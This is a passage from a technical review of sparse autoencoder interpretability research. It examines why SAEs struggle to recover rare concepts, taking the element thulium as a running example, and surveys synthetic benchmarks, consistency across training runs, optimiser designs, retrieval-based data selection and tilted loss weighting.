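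Small SAEs also combined unrelated concepts in a single latent. One latent in an SAE with 4,096 latents responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films, while the largest SAE had separate latents for them. A rare concept may therefore first appear as a small part of a latent for something more common, and that latent's explanation is unlikely to mention it.

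The theory guarantees much less than the Claude 3 Sonnet rule suggests. For an SAE with m latents, it guarantees recovery only of features whose frequency exceeds, by some constant factor, the combined frequency of all features outside the m most common. If frequency falls with the square of rank, the number of guaranteed features grows as the square root of m, so doubling that number takes four times as many latents. The guarantee is a lower limit, so it doesn't contradict the rule, and in simulations SAEs recovered many more features than it guarantees.

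### Latents that seldom fire

A latent that rarely fires in a large SAE doesn't necessarily represent a rare concept, because many such latents don't represent anything. In the very wide SAEs that Bricken and colleagues trained on a one-layer language model, most latents belonged to an "ultralow density cluster" that fired extremely rarely and had no obvious meaning.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replicated the work in 2023 and found the same cluster. About 60% of his latents fired on fewer than 1 in 10,000 tokens. Leaving them out lowered the SAE's reconstruction score only from 92% to 91%.

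These latents also had nearly the same encoder direction. For 97.5% of them, the cosine similarity with the group's average direction was above 0.95, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The encoder determines when a latent fires, so these latents tended to fire on the same text, and one example activated 95% of them. Latents for thousands of different rare concepts would fire on different texts. The group's decoder directions, which determine what each latent adds to the reconstruction, looked random.

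Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (February 2024) explains the cluster as a by-product of the sparsity penalty, which suppresses latents before they become useful. On this account, some latents fail to find a useful decoder direction early in training. They increase the loss whenever they fire, so training makes them less likely to fire again. A few of the language model's neurons were weakly active on all text, and the SAE subtracted a fixed offset from its input, so the input from these neurons was nearly constant. Giving this input weights of the opposite sign lowered a latent's activation on every token. All the failing latents could use the same few neurons, so their encoder directions became similar.

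The same neurons would explain why Nanda found almost the same encoder direction when he trained a second SAE from a different random start. A direction can therefore reappear in a new training run because of the training method, without representing a concept.

Discarding every latent that fires on fewer than 1 in 10,000 tokens would remove any latent for a concept mentioned once in a million tokens. A better test is whether the texts that activate a latent have anything in common, and whether many other latents share its encoder direction.

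### Do separate training runs find the same latents?

An SAE starts from random weights, so two SAEs trained on the same data can end up with different latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared two 131,000-latent SAEs for Llama 3 8B. It paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other and counted the pair as shared if the two encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and the two decoder directions did too. Only 30% of the latents were shared.

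Rarer latents tend to be less consistent. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, trained three SAEs on the small model Pythia-160M, using 500 million tokens and 16,384 latents. They grouped the latents by how often they fired and compared their decoder directions with those of their counterparts in other runs:

| Firings per million tokens | Latents | Average cosine similarity |
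|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,000 | 33 | 0.96 |

The rarest group is small and varied (standard deviation 0.28), so some rare latents did have close counterparts. Even the rarest latents in the table fired about a hundred times as often as a thulium latent would. A latent that fires once per million tokens would have fired about 500 times in the training data, which was often too few for separate runs to learn matching latents.

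Other studies find a weaker link with frequency. In a comparison of nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, Paulo and Belrose found that the latents that fired least were the ones no other run contained. But many other unshared latents fired more often than latents that every run contained. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict which latents would reappear in other runs. Firing frequency alone had an AUROC of 0.61, meaning that a latent that reappeared fired more often than one that didn't in 61% of random pairs. (Guessing would give 50%.)

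The closeness of a latent's decoder direction to its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE was a better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.82. Latents in crowded regions were more consistent than isolated ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They suggest that crowded regions may contain important concepts that every run has to represent.

Lim and colleagues' result provides little evidence about rare latents, though, because they excluded any latent that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, or about 76 times per million. This cutoff would exclude all the latents in the two rarest groups of Song and colleagues' table. Frequency could therefore matter a great deal below the cutoff even if it matters only a little above it.

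A latent may also fail to reappear because another run has represented the same information differently. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2. Latents that reappeared in at most 5% of the other runs fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for those that reappeared in at least 95%. In each run, the unstable latents together covered much the same region of activation space. Their explanations often described fragments of words or punctuation, and removing them had little effect on the model's predictions. These latents fired far more often than a thulium latent would, so the result may not apply to very rare concepts.

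Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs and built a new SAE from the ones most likely to reappear. It reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE, but choosing latents this way could remove rare concepts. Paulo and Belrose found that about 35% of latents appeared in only one of their nine runs, and some of these had clear meanings. When they compared the explanations from two runs, they found a clearly interpretable latent in one run that had no close counterpart in the other. It responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Researchers looking for a thulium latent may therefore do better to search several runs, keep latents that appear in only one, and test each on passages about thulium and its neighbours in the periodic table.

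## Do sparse autoencoders recover rare features when the true features are known?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) mostly fail to recover rare features in synthetic tests, where researchers choose the features and can check which ones an SAE has learned. They tend to find only the common features, even when they have a latent available for every feature. But the rarest features in these tests still fire thousands of times as often as the word "thulium" appears in text.

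### What a rare feature is worth to the loss

Suppose a feature is active on a fraction p of tokens and adds a vector of length m to the activation on each of them. If the SAE has no latent for the feature and its other latents don't compensate, the squared error rises by m² on those tokens, or by p·m² averaged over all tokens.

The SAE can also lower its loss by improving a latent it already has. If a common feature has p = 0.1 and its latent points about 6 degrees away from the right direction, 1% of m² is left unexplained. Correcting the direction lowers the loss by 0.1 × 0.01 × m² = 0.001m². Adding a latent for a missing feature of the same length with p = 0.00001 lowers it by only 0.00001m², a hundred times less, so the rare feature would have to be ten times as long to match the correction. For a feature of the original length that fires once per billion tokens, the reduction is a million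 times smaller than the one from the correction.

The sparsity penalty is not the main obstacle to recovering rare features. Suppose a feature of length m is active on a fraction p of tokens. If its latent has value a when the feature is active, the loss on that token is (m − a)² + λa, which is lowest at a = m − λ/2. Compared with leaving the feature out, this reduces the loss by (m − λ/2)² per active token, or p(m − λ/2)² on average. The reduction is positive for any feature longer than λ/2, however rare, so with unlimited latents and training, the best SAE would include all such features. When latents are limited, representing common features reduces the average loss more, which fits the rule that to recover a concept, an SAE needs about as many working latents as there are tokens between mentions of it.

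### A test with a latent for every feature

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 3,200 features with random directions in 100 dimensions. Each feature fired independently, with a frequency between 10^−5.5 (about once in 316,000 samples) and 10^−1.2 (about once in 16). The frequencies were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and about 20 features were active in each sample. They gave their SAEs 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, so both settings matched the data.

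The researchers compared four designs:

- TopK keeps the 20 largest latents for each sample.
- BatchTopK keeps the largest latents across a whole batch, so some samples can have more than others.
- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent.
- Matryoshka also requires the first latents to reconstruct the input without the later ones, which encourages the SAE to put general concepts first.

All four sparse autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance in the data, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. Matryoshka did slightly better than the others on features of medium frequency but missed some of the most frequent ones.

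The p·m² argument explains why so many missing features did so little damage. All the features had similar sizes, so each one's share of the variance depends mainly on how often it fires. The shares below follow from the frequency distribution:

| Firing frequency | Share of true features | Share of all feature activations |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 100 | 19% | 84% |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 23% | 14% |
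| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 23% | 1.4% |
| Less than 1 in 10,000 | 35% | 0.15% |

An SAE could miss every feature in the last two rows, more than half of the total, and still explain about 98% of the variance.

The same arithmetic suggests that the SAEs did something besides recover common features. The most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of activations. If each latent for these features had fired only when its own feature was present, together they could have explained about 55% of the variance, but the SAEs explained 71%. The other 16 percentage points or so must have come from latents that matched no true feature or that fired for features other than their own.

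Korznikov and colleagues don't report how many samples they used to train these SAEs, which makes the result for the rarest features hard to interpret. One million samples would contain about three examples of the rarest feature, probably too few for any method to recover it. With 200 million samples, there would be about 630 examples, and failing to recover the feature would be stronger evidence of a limitation in the SAE.

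Differences in how often features fire can't explain all of the failures. In a second version of the test, every feature fired in one of every 160 samples. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, so the data were sufficient, but the other three designs recovered almost none. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8, although the SAE explained about 67% of the variance. The researchers suggest that TopK's strict limit on each sample leaves fewer alternative ways to reconstruct the data.

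### Random directions on a real model

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so researchers judge SAEs by indirect measures. Korznikov and colleagues tested these measures on SAEs that had little chance of learning the right directions. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B. In one version, each decoder column had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. In 2,304 dimensions, the chance that any column starts close enough to a given feature to learn it is practically zero.

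This SAE still explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for a fully trained one. Explanations of its latents scored 0.88, against 0.90, and it did as well on a test of changing specific facts in the model's answers (0.73 against 0.72). The best of the random versions detected a concept from a single latent with an accuracy of 0.69, against 0.72 for full training. Full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance and in about two-thirds of those on the other two measures tested, but the gaps are small for SAEs whose directions are almost random.

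The detection tasks covered common concepts such as sentiment, profession and language. A large SAE can match some of these by chance, so the scores are weak evidence about rare ones. The researchers compared rarely active latents only informally, and only in the image model CLIP, by looking at images that activated latents with a firing frequency below 0.1%. In two of the four layers, some trained latents had clearer meanings than random ones, but in the other two, many trained latents were ambiguous.

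### A larger and more realistic benchmark

Features in a language model don't fire independently. A feature for golden retrievers is active only when a more general feature for dogs is, and some topics tend to appear together. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) builds both kinds of dependence into a benchmark with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and about 34 features active at a time. Of these features, 10,880 form 128 trees, where a feature can fire only if its parent does and at most one of a parent's children can fire. The benchmark also has weaker random correlations across all the features.

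They recommend testing SAEs with 4,096 latents because SAEs for language models also have fewer latents than the model has features. After training on 200 million samples, Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an average F1 score of about 0.88. Supervised linear probes averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The activations therefore held the information in linear form, but the SAEs didn't separate it as well as the probes did.

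These scores don't show how many rare features the SAEs missed. The benchmark matches each latent to the true feature it most resembles and averages F1 over the latents, so a feature without a latent doesn't lower the score. An SAE with 4,096 latents can match at most a quarter of the features, and could score perfectly while missing the rest. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give no results by frequency, although they note that very rare features are hard to learn and very frequent ones dominate the reconstruction loss.

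One variation lowered the frequencies of all the features by the same factor, and the ranking of the designs stayed broadly the same. This doesn't test the kind of rarity that matters for the loss, because every feature's p·m² also falls by the same factor, so rare features affect the loss as much relative to common ones as before.

The benchmark also doesn't include features as rare as those in real text. Its base frequencies run from 0.4 down to 0.0005, and its average feature sizes from 5 down to 4. Leaving out the most common feature therefore adds about 1,250 times as much squared reconstruction error as leaving out the rarest. In English, "the" is about 70 million times as frequent as a word that occurs once per billion. Even the benchmark's rarest features fire about 100,000 times in 200 million samples, while a feature as rare as thulium would fire 0.2 times on average. The benchmark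 can therefore test how SAEs treat less common features when examples are plentiful, but not when there are few or none.

Results also depend on how researchers train the SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench and measured how similar the true features were, on average, to the closest latents. With 20 active latents, TopK scored 0.64 and Matryoshka was last at 0.31. Yet Matryoshka was the best design in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's own tests, which didn't include TopK. The two teams used different settings and slightly different measures. So some of the poor recovery in the test with 3,200 features could come from the training settings rather than the designs.

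Explained variance can even improve while an SAE recovers the true features less well. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time, each to explain what the earlier ones left over, had the best reconstruction in SynthSAEBench but poor F1 scores. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, so that feature directions overlapped more, these SAEs explained more of the variance but matched the true features less well.

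### An error that counts every feature equally

One response is to measure the error separately for each feature and then take a plain average. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, propose a measure of this kind, the frequency-invariant feature reconstruction error. It pairs each true feature j with one latent, choosing the pairs so that their directions are as similar as possible overall. Let c be the vector that feature j contributes to a sample, and ĉ the vector that its latent contributes. The error for feature j is

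rⱼ = (average of ‖c − ĉ‖²) / (average of ‖c‖²)

where both averages cover only the samples in which feature j is active. The final score is the average of rⱼ over all features. A perfectly recovered feature has an error of 0, and one whose latent never fires has an error of 1. The error can exceed 1 if the latent contributes something worse than nothing.

The two features from the start of this section show the difference. Suppose the SAE reconstructs the common feature with a 1% error and leaves out the rare one:

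| Change to the SAE | Reduction in mean squared error | Reduction in frequency-invariant error |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect the common feature (p = 0.1) | 0.001m² | 0.005 |
| Add the rare feature (p = 0.00001) | 0.00001m² | 0.5 |

Perfecting the common feature improves mean squared error a hundred times as much as adding the rare one does, but under the new measure this ratio is reversed.

Wang and colleagues tested their measure on a toy problem with 32 features in 16 dimensions, with three features active at a time. They varied how steeply feature frequency fell with rank. Their measure was a much better indicator than mean squared error of how well the SAEs had recovered the true directions. However, under Zipf's law, the rarest of 32 features is only about 32 times less likely to appear than the most common, so the problem contains no very rare features.

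The formula also doesn't count false alarms, because it uses only samples in which the feature is present. A latent that reconstructs thulium perfectly but also fires on every other metal would have an error of 0. For a rare feature, such false alarms can easily outnumber the true detections. The measure excludes any feature that never appears in the test sample. Because it requires the true features, researchers can't calculate it for a language model or train a language model's SAE to minimise it.

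Wang and colleagues propose an SAE design that extends Matryoshka by putting every latent in a strict order, with the most frequent features first, though it is not mainly meant as a remedy for rare features. In a toy problem with 100 features, its latents had an average similarity of 0.81 to the true features, compared with 0.48 for an ordinary TopK SAE. During this training, the researchers froze the early latents one by one because the later ones otherwise received very little training signal. They didn't freeze latents on Gemma-2-2B, where separate runs agreed well on the early latents but much less on the later ones.

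### Changing which latents can fire

Other designs change which latents compete to be active. In BatchTopK, latents compete for places across a whole batch. Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*, worry that rare latents with very high values take places from more informative ones that fire regularly, which is almost the opposite of the concern here. Their design, Sampled-SAE, first scores every latent over the batch, then lets only the highest-scoring ones compete.

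The two scores that worked best use the sum of a latent's squared values over the batch, so this step selects for roughly the same p·m² that already disadvantages rare features. In a batch of 4,096 tokens, a latent that fires once with a value of 10 has a sum of 100, and it ranks below a latent that fires on 10% of the tokens with a value of 1, which has a sum of about 410. Moderately rare latents can still rank high if their values are large enough. By the formula, a latent with a value of 100 on 5% of the samples scores higher than one with a value of 10 on half of them, since 0.05 × 100² is 500 and 0.5 × 10² is 50. The paper describes the opposite ranking for these two latents.

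Oozeer and colleagues trained these SAEs on the small model Pythia-160M, using 25 million tokens. The best versions had two to three times as many latents active on more than 10% of tokens as BatchTopK did, and they detected common concepts better, but BatchTopK reconstructed activations more accurately. The researchers also built a synthetic test with features that fired on 2% or 20% of samples, but Sampled-SAE trained poorly on it, and they had not yet measured how many features of each kind it recovered. This design would probably make a thulium latent harder to find.

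*Group Bias Adaptation* tries to cover the whole range of firing frequencies instead. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a critical survey of 138 studies, reports the method's results on synthetic data with 128 features. It recovered all the features when the frequencies it assumed covered the true ones, but only 3.9% when they did not. TopK was also sensitive to its settings, recovering 98.4% of the features with 20 active latents but 23.4% with 50. Researchers can choose these settings correctly on synthetic data because they know the true frequencies, but they don't know them for a language model.

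### Learning rare features faster

A rare feature also takes longer to learn. Training adjusts a latent's decoder column using a correction averaged over many samples, and only samples that contain the feature contribute usefully. If the feature is active with probability p, the average correction is proportional to p. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design called BeFOND that compensates for this.

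In the simplest case of a single isolated feature, the error in the decoder column after training time t is

- ordinary gradient: error = starting error × e^(−ηpt)
- natural gradient: error = starting error × e^(−ηt)

where η is the learning rate. With the ordinary gradient, a feature with p = 0.00001 takes 10,000 times as long to reach the same relative accuracy as one with p = 0.1. The *natural gradient* takes into account how much each change in the parameters alters the model's predictions. Here this amounts to dividing the correction by the feature's frequency, so both features take equally long.

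Most SAEs already use Adam, an optimiser that partly corrects for such differences by rescaling each weight's updates. Vafaii and colleagues calculate how much of the problem remains when the frequency of K features falls as a power α of rank. With the ordinary gradient, the slowest direction takes at least K^α times as long as the fastest. With Adam, under simplified conditions, the ratio is at least K^(α/2). For a million features that follow Zipf's law (α = 1), Adam would reduce the minimum ratio from a million to a thousand.

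The proof that the natural gradient removes the difference completely holds only under strict conditions. The latents' estimated activity must be treated as fixed and must match what the model expected beforehand. More importantly for rare features, the method can only rescale information present in the batch. Training batches contained 2,048 samples, so a feature with a frequency of 0.0005 appears about once per batch on average. A feature that fires once per billion samples would appear in about one batch in 490,000.

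BeFOND also changes how the SAE decides which latents are active. An ordinary encoder computes most latents in one step, each from its own weighted sum of the input, which leaves them open to interference. BeFOND updates its estimates repeatedly, lowering a latent's estimate when other latents already account for the same part of the input. The researchers compare this to finding wet grass, which rain or a sprinkler could explain. If the roof is also wet, rain becomes more likely, so the sprinkler becomes less likely.

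The researchers tested BeFOND on SynthSAEBench with 16,384 latents, one for each true feature. They measured recovery of rare features with Rare F1, the average F1 over the least frequent quarter of the true features. Unlike an average over latents, Rare F1 falls when the SAE misses one of these features. BeFOND scored higher than every other design tested, both on Rare F1 and on all features together. The researchers also separately tuned a version with ordinary gradients, which needed more updates and recovered the features less well.

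This is the most direct evidence that a change in design can help with less frequent features. But even the rarest feature in this test had a frequency of about 0.0005, so it appeared about 90,000 times in the 182 million samples used to train the decoder. The SAE also had as many latents as there were features, which no SAE for a large language model is likely to have. The result shows that BeFOND makes better use of plentiful examples of infrequent features, but the test did not include features with only a handful of examples.

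On Gemma-2-2B, Vafaii and colleagues compared BeFOND with released SAEs of the same size (524,288 latents) that had been trained on 8 billion tokens. BeFOND matched the released SAEs' accuracy at detecting concepts from a single latent after about 6 million tokens, and after 50 million it reached 78.9%, compared with their 77.4%. Needing so little data is useful for common concepts, but thulium would most likely not appear at all in 50 million tokens. Vafaii and colleagues also found that training BeFOND took 12 to 14 times as long as training BatchTopK. Researchers who want BeFOND to learn a thulium latent would still have to change the training data so that thulium appears more often.

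### From synthetic features to language

In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against using synthetic results to rank methods for language models. Researchers can compare an SAE with the features that generated synthetic data, but with a language model they have to propose what a latent means and then test that interpretation. Lamsiyah and colleagues interpret the results for Group Bias Adaptation as evidence that recovery depends on assumptions about sparsity and frequency, not of which method will work best on text.

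TopK was by far the best design in the test with 3,200 features. But when Korznikov and colleagues trained it on Gemma-2-2B, versions with random components came about as close to matching its performance as they had with the other designs. The researchers conclude that TopK's advantage came from the simplified data.

On both SynthSAEBench and language models, Matryoshka SAEs detect concepts well despite poor reconstruction, and supervised probes do better than SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that failures on synthetic data should carry over more reliably than successes, because a design that can't recover features that really are linear directions is unlikely to work on a real model. For rare features, this argument also requires that the real model has learned a direction for the feature. The benchmark gives every feature a direction, however rarely it fires, but a language model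 may not have learned one for thulium, in which case an SAE without a thulium latent would be describing the model correctly.

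## Does choosing or reweighting the training data bring rare concepts into a sparse autoencoder?

Choosing the training data can help a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learn rare concepts, because it changes how often they appear in the training text. Several teams have found that SAEs reconstruct text on a subject much better after training on that subject. There is much less evidence that they also gain latents for the rare concepts within it. Reweighting concentrates training on badly reconstructed examples, but these can just as easily be noise as examples of rare concepts.

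In principle, choosing the training data can greatly reduce the number of latents an SAE needs to capture a rare concept. Suppose a researcher finds all 2,000 or so mentions of thulium in a 2-trillion-token corpus and puts those passages into a training set of 14 million tokens. Thulium now comes up once per 7,000 tokens instead of once per billion. By the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, an SAE would need about 7,000 working latents for an even chance of having one for thulium, instead of about a billion. This assumes that the rule holds for hand-picked text and that the language model has learned about thulium.

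### Building a specialised SAE

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2025), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, turned this idea into a recipe for what they call specialised SAEs:

1. Collect a small seed set of text about the subject.
2. Search a large corpus for related text.
3. Take an SAE already trained on general text and continue training it on the retrieved text, with the usual loss.

They prefer retrieval to expert-written data because experts are expensive. One safety benchmark of 3,668 questions cost over $200,000 to develop. They estimate that indexing a corpus for retrieval costs about $5, compared with about $200 to train an SAE for the small model Gemma 2B from scratch.

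They compared three ways to choose the text. BM25, a standard search formula, scores a document higher when it shares words with the seed, especially uncommon ones, and adjusts for the document's length. Dense retrieval uses a second neural network, Contriever, to turn each text into a vector, then picks the documents whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as the seed's. It can therefore find a page about rare-earth metals that shares few words with the seed.

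The remaining method, TracIn, scores a candidate text z by how training the SAE on it would affect the SAE's loss on the seed z′. The score is the dot product of the two loss gradients, ∇L(z)·∇L(z′), where L(z) is the SAE's loss on the candidate and L(z′) is its loss on the seed. A small training step of size η on z changes the seed's loss by about −η∇L(z)·∇L(z′), so training on a high-scoring text should also improve the reconstruction of the seed. Computing gradients for a whole corpus takes a lot of compute, so Muhamed and colleagues first cut the corpus to 1% with BM25 or dense retrieval, then reranked only the remaining text with TracIn.

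### The physics experiment

For physics, the seed was 9,200 tokens from research papers. The researchers expanded it about 1,500-fold, to 13.9 million tokens from OpenWebText, the web text used to train the general SAE. They then trained the 16,384-latent SAE on this text for another 1,000 steps. For comparison, they trained the same SAE further on OpenWebText as a whole, so extra training alone can't explain the differences.

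The researchers tested each SAE by replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measuring how well the model still predicted the next token. One test used 4.8 million tokens of physics papers, in the same style as the seed. The other used 700,000 tokens of physics questions and instructions, to check whether the SAE had learned physics or only the style of research papers.

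TracIn reranking did best on the papers, whichever search came before it. Dense retrieval was slightly behind, followed by BM25, and training on all of OpenWebText did worst. BM25 did much worse on the questions than on the papers. So did an SAE trained repeatedly on the seed alone, which suggests that this SAE had fitted the seed's style. Dense retrieval is probably the sensible default, because it beat BM25 in both tests and reranking added little. A similar experiment in the 2024 version of *Decoding Dark Matter* expanded 4,072 seed tokens of toxic text to 5.25 million and gave much the same ranking.

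These are averages over physics text, so common physics vocabulary influences them most. Retrieval is also limited by how many mentions the corpus contains. OpenWebText has about 40 gigabytes of text, or roughly 10 billion tokens, so at one mention per billion tokens it would contain about ten mentions of thulium. Even if retrieval found all ten, thulium would appear once per 1.4 million tokens of the training set, which is still far too rare for an SAE with 16,384 latents by the Claude 3 Sonnet rule. And 1,000 training steps of 4,096 tokens cover only about 4 million tokens, so they would include about three of the ten mentions.

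### Did the specialised SAEs find rare concepts?

Muhamed and colleagues looked for rare concepts indirectly, through the tokens each latent promotes. They multiplied each latent's decoder direction by the matrix that turns activations into scores for the next token, and listed the ten tokens whose scores rose most. A token counted as covered if it appeared on at least one latent's list. The SAE trained on text chosen by dense retrieval covered more of the rare tokens in physics papers than the one trained on all of OpenWebText, and many of these tokens were physics terms.

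This evidence is encouraging but weak. Muhamed and colleagues say that it assumes the lists correctly show what the latents represent. A latent can promote a token without detecting the matching concept, as with the neuron that promotes "John" for both a password cracker and a Gospel. The test also counts tokens, so it can't cover names that have no token of their own. "Rare" here means rare in a few million tokens of physics papers, and a token that appears once in the 4.8 million test tokens is about 200 times as frequent as thulium.

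The published explanations of individual latents also describe more ordinary features than one might hope. Among the first ten latents, those active on physics papers responded to features such as commas, equations, abbreviated journal names and the digit 0 in citations, both before and after specialisation. A latent for academic and scientific writing also appeared after specialisation. Ten latents out of 16,384 are too few to prove much, but they show how much of its capacity an SAE can use for the format of a subject's texts.

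A more direct test would check, before and after training, whether any latent fires on passages about a rare concept, such as thulium, but not on passages about its closest neighbours, such as erbium.

The paper's most striking result, a gain of 12.5 percentage points, comes from removing gender information from a classifier. The researchers trained the classifier on the small model Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses in Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. The training data included only male professors and female nurses, so the classifier could rely on gender instead of profession. The researchers then searched for the latents that carried gender information, switched them off, and tested the classifier on equal numbers of men and women in each profession. To specialise the SAEs, they retrieved 8 million tokens using just five biographies as the seed.

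The table gives accuracy for whichever of the four groups did worst. Without any correction it was 24.4%.

| SAE used to remove gender information | General SAE | Specialised SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Full size | 76.0% | 88.5% |
| Full size, classifier retrained afterwards | 89.0% | 89.5% |
| Cut to 4,096 latents | 48.6% | 78.8% |
| Cut to 4,096 latents, classifier retrained | 57.1% | 88.5% |

Gender is a common concept in English text, where pronouns and first names appear often. The gain also nearly disappears once the classifier is retrained. The results from the smaller SAEs are more relevant to rare concepts. Cutting the SAE to an eighth of its size removed latents that the task needed, and training on selected text largely made up for the loss. So specialisation can restore missing latents, at least for concepts that are common in the new text.

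### Giving the worst examples more weight

Even within physics, the ordinary loss favours common features, since each one counts in proportion to how often it fires. Muhamed and colleagues therefore also tried a different objective, which Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, had developed as a general method. For N examples with losses L₁ to L_N, the tilted loss is

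(1/t) · log( (1/N) · Σ exp(t·Lᵢ) )

where t is the tilt. Each example's share of the gradient is exp(t·Lᵢ) divided by the sum of these terms over all the examples. Suppose four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5:

| Tilt t | Tilted loss | Gradient weight of the hardest example |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.28 | 0.6% |
| 0 (ordinary average) | 2 | 25% |
| 1 | 3.67 | 95% |
| 10 | 4.86 | almost 100% |

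At t = 1, exp(5) is about 148.4 and the three copies of exp(1) add up to about 8.2. The hardest example therefore gets 148.4/156.6, or about 95%, of the weight, and the tilted loss is log(156.6/4), or about 3.67. As t rises, the tilted loss approaches the largest loss in the batch.

Tilting removes much of the disadvantage that rare features have in SAE training. A token with a badly reconstructed feature can dominate the loss for its batch, however seldom the feature occurs elsewhere. But the token has to be in the batch, and ordinary text almost never mentions thulium, so tilting works best on text that someone has already selected.

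Muhamed and colleagues used very large tilts, t = 500 and t = 10⁹. At t = 500, if the losses on two examples differ by 0.01, the one with the higher loss gets about 150 times the weight of the other. At t = 10⁹, each training step depends almost entirely on the example with the highest loss in its batch.

They first tried this on a tiny model trained on children's stories, using SAEs with 64 latents. Tilting lowered the largest errors and the errors on rare tokens but slightly raised the average error. Li and colleagues' theory predicts this pattern for simpler models, where increasing the tilt never raises the maximum loss and never lowers the average. In the physics SAEs, tilting increased the share of covered tokens that were rare. Prediction quality was similar to that of ordinary training when about 85 to 100 latents were active per token, but reconstruction was worse outside that range.

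Muhamed and colleagues describe the choice between ordinary and tilted training as a tradeoff between precision and recall. Ordinary training gives narrow latents that allow fine control over a concept but may miss rare ones, while tilted training gives broader latents that catch more rare concepts but allow less control. They base this on coverage of tail tokens and on how widely latents fire. They didn't use labelled examples of rare concepts, so they didn't measure precision and recall in the usual sense. A broad latent that fires on every obscure metal would have perfect recall for thulium, but a researcher couldn't use it to identify which metal the text was about.

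The tilted SAE's latents were also easier to explain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote an explanation of each latent from its ten strongest examples, then used the explanation to predict which new passages would activate the latent. Its predictions were better for the tilted SAE than for the general one, but specialising the SAE without tilting didn't improve them. Broad concepts are easier to describe, so the better predictions don't show that the tilted latents represent rare concepts.

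The 2024 version also gives a formal argument that tilting should produce more interpretable latents, because they encode the data in fewer bits. The argument assumes that tilting makes activations much sparser on the rare group and slightly less sparse on the common one. Its worked example also contains an error. In the common group of 900 points, the chance that a latent is active rises from 0.10 to 0.12, and Muhamed and colleagues say this adds 0.031 bits per point. The correct figure is 0.060, which turns the example's saving of 25.2 bits per latent into a loss of 1.2 bits. The example therefore doesn't satisfy the argument's condition, although other numbers would.

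### Rare concept or noise?

A high loss means only that the SAE reconstructs an example badly. The example might contain a rare concept or just be garbled text. Li and colleagues explain that a positive tilt magnifies outliers of every kind and a negative tilt suppresses them, so the user has to decide in advance whether the outliers matter. When they replaced 40% of the targets in a drug-activity dataset with noise, a tilt of −2 reduced the test error from 2.83 to 1.10, almost as low as when they removed the noisy examples. The later theoretical paper *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (Aminian, Asadi and colleagues, 2024) also studies robustness to noisy outliers under a negative tilt, whereas rare concepts call for a positive one.

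Experiments with image classifiers show that prioritizing high-loss examples can work badly when the data is noisy. *Prioritized training on points that are learnable* (2021) added random labels to 10% of the data in three datasets and found that the highest-loss examples were overwhelmingly the mislabelled ones. Training on them did much worse than training on a random selection. *When does loss-based prioritization fail?* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) also found that methods favouring high-loss examples got worse on noisy and corrupted data.

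SAEs train without labels, so mislabelled examples can't distort the weighting, but the many formatting and encoding errors in web text could. A strong tilt toward high-error activations would also favour long activations, whatever they represent, because an activation twice as long has four times the squared error at the same relative error. Dividing each squared error by the activation's squared length would fix this, but it wouldn't help with garbled text. The simplest check would be to read the tokens that receive the most weight during training.

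Li and colleagues have a partial solution for data that is both noisy and unbalanced. They apply a negative tilt within each group of examples to ignore outliers, and a positive tilt between groups to protect small ones. In principle, SAE training could treat each subject as a group. But someone would have to sort the text into subjects first, and a rare concept inside a large group could still look like an outlier.

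### SAEs for a single domain

Another option is to train an SAE on one domain from the start. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) did this for medicine, using about 50 million tokens of exam questions and research summaries. The resulting SAEs for two Gemma 2 models explained 15 to 20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope, a set of general SAEs from Google DeepMind. Individual latents matched concepts such as infectious mononucleosis and fractures of the femur, while the paper's examples from Gemma Scope included latents for "often" and "get".

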